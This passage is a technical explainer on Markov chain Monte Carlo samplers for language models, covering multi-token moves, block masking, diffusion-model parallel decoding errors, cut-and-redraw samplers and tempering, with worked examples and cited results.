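In the two-phrase example, if the chain removes both words and draws a new pair, with the same probabilities as before, it gets from "New York" to "San Diego" in about two steps on average, compared with 202 when it redraws one word at a time. If the hybrids have a probability of one in a million, redrawing both words still takes about two steps, while redrawing one at a time takes about a million.

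This is harder with longer texts because the number of possible replacements grows quickly. There are about $10^{47}$ ways to fill ten gaps from GPT-2's vocabulary, far too many to score, so practical samplers need a way to find good combinations without trying them all.

### Searching over several words

The single-word chain that would have taken about $10^{12}$ steps to delete one "is" led Zhang and colleagues to build a sampler that changes up to three words per step. It works with templates, in which some words are fixed and each gap accepts only one category of word, such as question words or auxiliary verbs. Each step goes as follows:

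1. Pick three positions at random.
2. List every combination of operations at those positions. At each one, the program can replace or insert a word of any category, delete the word or leave it alone.
3. Count the rules that each template breaks, and almost always keep only the templates that break the fewest.
4. Fill the gaps with words that a language model suggests, and pick one of the completed sentences in proportion to its score.
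5. Accept or reject that sentence by the Metropolis–Hastings formula.

With three categories, each position has eight options, so the program lists 512 templates instead of more than 100 trillion combinations of words. In the Paris example, one step can move "is" to the front, giving "Is Paris located in France?". Another can delete "France" and insert "Which" and "country", giving "Which country is Paris located in?". Zhang and colleagues report an acceptance probability of 100% for both steps.

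The larger moves roughly doubled to quadrupled the share of proposals that the chain accepted:

| Task | Accepted, one word at a time | Accepted, up to three words |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 5.5% | 24.5% |
| Commands | 5.5% | 15.7% |
| Positive sentences | 6.7% | 11.1% |

For the positive sentences, a separate program scored the results from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The larger moves raised the average score only from 0.86 to 0.88 when the required keywords came from positive sentences, but from 0.35 to 0.53 when they came from negative ones. The larger moves helped most where the sentiment had to change, though the average still reached only about the middle of the scale. Human judges also preferred the questions from the three-word sampler, which received 384 of 580 votes.

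The tree search makes larger moves, but it also steers towards sentences that satisfy the rules, so better suggestions probably account for some of the gain. The single-word chain took extra steps so that both samplers could change the same number of words, but the amount of computation still differed. Zhang and colleagues kept only the best-scoring sentence from each run, so their results show how well a sampler finds good sentences, not whether it visits them at the right frequencies.

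### Rewriting the whole sentence

At each step, Forristal and colleagues prompt another language model, Google's Flan-T5-XXL, to rewrite the current sentence, for example in the style of Shakespeare, and then accept or reject the result. A rewrite can change the sentence's length and any number of its words, so "How are you?" can become "How art thou?" in one move.

They tested the sampler on the paraphrases that LLaMA-7B writes of one 13-token sentence. Because LLaMA-7B writes from left to right, they could also draw exact samples for comparison. They ran 100 chains with their sampler and 100 with Mix and Match, the BERT-based one-token sampler they criticize, and compared the energies of the final sentences with those of 1,000 exact samples. The average energy from the whole-sentence chains was closer to that of the exact samples, although each of these chains used 10 passes of LLaMA and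 each one-token chain used 130.

This is encouraging, but it comes from a single sentence, and two sets of paraphrases can have the same average energy and still differ in content. The pass count also doesn't include the compute needed to run Flan-T5-XXL, a much larger model than BERT.

The acceptance rule is a more serious problem. Flan-T5-XXL often repeated the sentence unchanged, which slowed the chain, so Forristal and colleagues changed the formula to

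$$A=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')\,q(x\mid x)}{p(x)\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

The standard formula uses $q(x\mid x')$, the chance of proposing the reverse change, but this one uses $q(x\mid x)$, the chance of repeating the current sentence. Suppose the model repeats any sentence half the time and proposes a particular rewrite, or its reversal, once in 1,000 times. If the rewrite is 100 times less probable than the original, the standard rule accepts it once in 100 proposals. The altered rule gives 0.01 × 0.5/0.001, or 5, so it always accepts the rewrite. It also always accepts the reversal, so if these were the only two sentences, the chain would spend equal time on both. Forristal and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is approximate and say it worked well in practice, but it no longer guarantees that the chain visits each sentence with the right frequency.

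They also tested the sampler on changes of style. Their combined score is the average similarity to a reference rewrite, with zero for any sentence that is not fluent or not in the requested style. As a further comparison, they prompted Flan-T5-XXL several times without running a chain and kept the rewrite with the lowest energy:

| Change of style | One-token chain | Whole-sentence chain | Best of several rewrites |
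|---|---|---|---|
| Modern to Shakespearean | 0.051 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Shakespearean to modern | 0.151 | 0.320 | 0.329 |
| Informal to formal | 0.032 | 0.504 | 0.408 |
| Formal to informal | 0.266 | 0.382 | 0.385 |

The whole-sentence chain did much better than the one-token chain in every direction, but picking the best of several rewrites worked just as well in two of the four. That method used 10 rewrites per sentence for the Shakespeare tasks, while the chains made 200 proposals. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a good rewriting model.

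The one-token chain made only 8% of informal sentences formal, but it made 95% of formal sentences informal, slightly more than the whole-sentence chain. This is probably because one slangy word can make a sentence informal, whereas a formal sentence can't contain any. But only 65% of the sentences it made informal were fluent.

Rewriting a whole sentence at once can also lose content. For example, "A challenge, on my life", which means roughly "I bet it's a challenge", became "A challenge? I'd like a challenge on my life." To limit this, the target distribution gives higher probability to sentences that are similar to the original. One-token moves can lose content too. Once a sampler has blanked out a name, it is unlikely to propose the same name again, and Mix and Match changed a "large" tale into a "simpler" one.

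### Blanking out a block

A more direct method is to mask several tokens and have a masked language model fill them all in. In *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks Behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings*, Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) compared this with changing one token at a time. They used masked models to propose changes, and accepted or rejected each one based on an energy that sums the model's scores for every token.

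When the chains translated from German to English with one-token moves, they accepted about 90% of proposals, but only 11–13% of steps produced a new text. In most of the other steps, the model redrew the token already there. With block moves, about 41% of steps produced a new translation. For text that BERT wrote freely, block moves raised the rate only from about 9% to 20%, because the chain rejected more of the proposals.

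The translations also improved slightly. For one of the two energies that Goyal and colleagues tested, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 24.7 to 26.8. But a new text isn't necessarily in a new mode, since a chain could only exchange synonyms in all its moves.

Larger blocks are more likely to be rejected, so the researchers began with large blocks and gradually made them smaller. One reason for the rejections is that the model fills each gap independently. Suppose both words of "New York" are blanked out. The first gap is equally likely to get "New" or "San", and the second "York" or "Diego", so half of the proposals are hybrids such as "San York", which the chain nearly always rejects. It proposes "San Diego" a quarter of the time and so takes four steps on average to reach it, twice as many as if it drew the words as a pair.

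Four steps is still far fewer than 202, but this advantage shrinks quickly as the block grows. If a ten-word phrase has two equally common versions that share no words, filling the gaps independently produces the other version once in 1,024 attempts, and for a 20-word phrase about once in a million. Drawing the words jointly would produce the other version half the time at any length.

### Why the tokens must be chosen jointly

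The same problem arises when diffusion language models write a text from scratch, because they fill in several blanks at each step, usually without an acceptance test to remove mismatches. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* gives the example of a prompt that says the answer is either Harry Potter or Star Wars, followed by two blanks. When the model fills them independently, the most probable answer is "Harry Wars".

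If the model's two predictions both came from one distribution over these two titles, "Harry Wars" could never be more probable than the more popular title. The predictions must therefore also conflict, with "Harry" ahead in the first gap and "Wars" in the second. But independent filling can favour a hybrid even when every prediction is exactly right. An example comes from Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models*. Suppose a model has learned three equally common sums:

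- 2 + 2 = 4
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 3 + 2 = 5

Of the three sums 2 + 2 = 4, 2 + 3 = 5 and 3 + 2 = 5, two have 2 as the first number, two have 2 as the second number, and two have 5 as the result. Filling the three gaps independently at these frequencies therefore gives "2 + 2 = 5" a probability of 8/27, or about 30%, twice that of any of the correct sums.

The errors become more frequent as the model fills more gaps at once. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the diffusion model Dream solved 42.7% of the problems when it filled two tokens per step, 17.7% with four and 3.1% with eight. *Rethinking Soft Tokens* raises these figures to 50.6%, 32.3% and 14.0% by representing each unfilled gap as a mixture of its most likely tokens, so that the predictions can influence one another before the model settles on any of them.

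Ren and colleagues let the model fill the gaps, then repair the text by replacing, inserting and deleting tokens. Replacing one token can turn "2 + 2 = 5" into "2 + 2 = 4", "2 + 3 = 5" or "3 + 2 = 5". They report gains of 33.6 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems and 11.6 on HumanEval, using an eighth of the usual number of diffusion steps. They designed the repairs to remove errors, not to produce each correct text at the right frequency.

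For chains, independent updates can cause much longer delays. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a sampler that redraws every position at once, each based on the old tokens at the other positions, with no acceptance test. In the two-phrase example, this sampler turns "New Diego" into "San York", because "San" fits the old "Diego" and "York" fits the old "New". The next step usually turns it back, and the chain alternates between the two hybrids for about 50 steps at a time. It spends half its steps on them, although their combined probability should be 1%.

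In the theory, each position has one of two values, plus or minus. A group of $m$ positions strongly tend to match one another, and the other positions are independent. A slight bias makes it most probable that the whole group is plus. Li and colleagues describe this as a toy version of words that grammar or meaning ties together. If most of the group starts at minus, each position sees mostly minuses around it and probably becomes or stays minus. When the links are very strong, their result implies that, with probability $1-\delta$, the minuses keep their majority for about

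$$\frac{\delta}{2}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(m-2)^2}{2m}\right)$$

steps or more. For 50 linked positions and $\delta=0.1$, that is about 500 million steps, even though each step redraws the whole text.

A sampler that draws a block jointly can flip the whole group in one step, but only if the block contains the whole group. Suppose ten of a text's 100 positions are linked. A random block of 50 positions includes all ten about once in 1,700 steps, while a block of 90 does so about once in three. Li and colleagues prove that the joint sampler reaches the best state in one step while the independent one stays stuck, but they assume blocks that cover nearly the whole text. They also prove that a standard language model can't draw such a block jointly if it fills all the gaps in one pass.

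Parallel models trained on real translations produce a similar error. In every dataset that Li and colleagues tested, their parallel models mistakenly repeated a word at least twice as often as left-to-right models did.

### Redrawing everything after a cut

A left-to-right model can sample many tokens jointly because it draws each one conditional on all the tokens before it. Cut-and-redraw samplers, such as those of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues and of Karan and Du, use this to rewrite everything after a chosen point, then accept or reject the result.

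The position of the cut limits what such a move can change. If the sampler cuts "The black cat sleeps" after "The", the new ending will almost certainly be in English. A cut after "I'm sorry, but I" will usually lead to another refusal. Only a cut before the first word leaves both language and stance open. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' proof for their sampler requires a nonzero probability of such a cut.

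They describe three ways of choosing the point. One gives every position the same chance, another favours positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, and the third always starts again from the beginning. Starting again makes it easy to propose a text in another mode, but the chain may reject it. Suppose the target is the fourth power of the model's probabilities and the proposals come from the unsharpened model. The acceptance probability is then

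$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{3}\right\}$$

A complete new text that is 5 nats less probable than the current one has about a three in ten million chance of being accepted. Replacing only the last few tokens usually changes the probability less, so the chain accepts it more often, but most of the text stays the same.

Karan and Du reduce this problem in two ways. They draw proposals from a low-temperature version of the model, which already favours probable tokens, and they build the text in blocks, cutting and redrawing it several times before adding each new block. In a typical setup, the text grows in blocks of 192 tokens to a total of 3,072. An early decision is much easier to revise while the text is short. If the sampler chooses cuts uniformly, about 5% fall within the first ten tokens when the text is one block long, but only 0.3% do once it is complete.

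A newer method tries to find the decisions directly. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, give the example of a mathematical proof. Once the model has chosen an approach, most of the remaining tokens carry it out, so a uniformly chosen cut will usually change only details. Their sampler instead cuts where the model suddenly becomes less certain about the next token. It measures uncertainty by the entropy,

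$$h_t=-\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})\ln p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

which is zero when only one next token is possible and high when many are about equally likely. The chance of a cut at position $t$ is proportional to

$$\max\{0,\ h_t-h_{t-1}\}^{4}$$

in their experiments, so a position with twice the rise in entropy is 16 times as likely to be chosen. They use the rise rather than the entropy itself because uncertainty often stays high for several tokens after a decision. The sampler also adjusts the acceptance probability, because the old and new texts may give the same cut different chances.

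To check that these rises mark real decisions, they cut solutions to mathematics problems at points with large and small rises, and wrote 16 new endings from each point. As expected, the share of distinct final answers was higher after large rises (0.63) than after small ones (0.47). But cuts at small rises, which were supposed to be unimportant, also often changed the answer.

Their theorem concerns an idealized text with $k$ decisions, in which all complete texts are about equally probable, every decision causes the same rise in entropy, and all other tokens are fixed. The chain then accepts most proposals, and a single accepted cut at or before the first decision redraws all $k$ decisions. If the first decision is at position $b_1$ of $T$ tokens, getting such a cut takes about $T/b_1$ steps with uniform cuts and about $k$ steps with entropy-based cuts. For a text of 3,000 tokens with eight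 decisions, the first at position 10, that is about 300 steps compared with eight.

On real problems the improvement is smaller. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Low-temperature sampling writes one answer from left to right without a chain:

| Model | Low-temperature sampling | Uniform cuts | Entropy-based cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
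| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.3 | 67.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.3 | 73.1 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 77.3 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.3 | 49.1 | 49.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 66.4 | 68.7 | 68.8 |

Entropy-based cuts scored higher than uniform cuts in all 20 combinations of five models and four problem sets, but often by less than one point. The two methods differ only in where they cut, so this is fairly direct evidence that the position matters. Entropy-based cuts also usually did better than writing several answers and keeping the most probable, with roughly the same number of generated tokens. But accuracy measures mixing only indirectly, because a chain can find better answers without visiting each kind of answer at the right frequency.

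As written, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's rule makes its earliest possible cut after the first token. If that token already determines whether an answer is in English or French, the sampler would also need some chance of restarting from the beginning to switch languages.

### Raising the temperature for a while

A chain can also keep its one-token moves, cross a barrier at high temperature, and then cool to produce fluent text. The temperature has to apply to the target distribution, because flattening only the proposals leaves the barrier in place. When Goyal and colleagues raised the temperature of the proposals alone, the chain proposed new tokens much more often but rejected nearly all of them.

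Annealing means gradually lowering the target's temperature during a run. With one of the energy functions tested, annealed chains raised the BLEU score on German–English translation from 20.3, for the rough translations they started from, to 30.1. An ordinary left-to-right system scored 30.2. Annealing is therefore a good way to find a probable text, but it can still produce the modes in the wrong proportions. For example, if one English answer has a probability of 0.8 and one French answer 0.2, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the ratio between them from 4 to 2. If the chain can no longer cross between them once it cools below 2, a third of the runs will end in French instead of a fifth.

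Parallel tempering avoids this error by running copies of the chain at several fixed temperatures and occasionally proposing that two copies exchange texts. If the copies have temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$ and texts $x_1$ and $x_2$, the acceptance probability is

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\!\left[\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)\big(E(x_1)-E(x_2)\big)\right]\right\}$$

A text can then cross between modes in a hot copy and return to the cold one, and the cold copy still has the right long-run frequencies. But hot copies tend to produce nonsense. Suppose the temperatures are 1 and 2, and each of the 20 tokens in the hot text is 3 nats more surprising than in the cold one. With a total difference of 60 nats, the copies exchange texts about once in $10^{13}$ attempts.

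Exchanges succeed much more often when the temperatures are closer. If the temperatures are 1 and 1.1 and the texts differ by 6 nats, 58% of exchanges succeed. But going from 1 to 2 in steps of 10% takes about nine copies, and a text has to pass through all of them to bring a new mode back to the copy at temperature 1.
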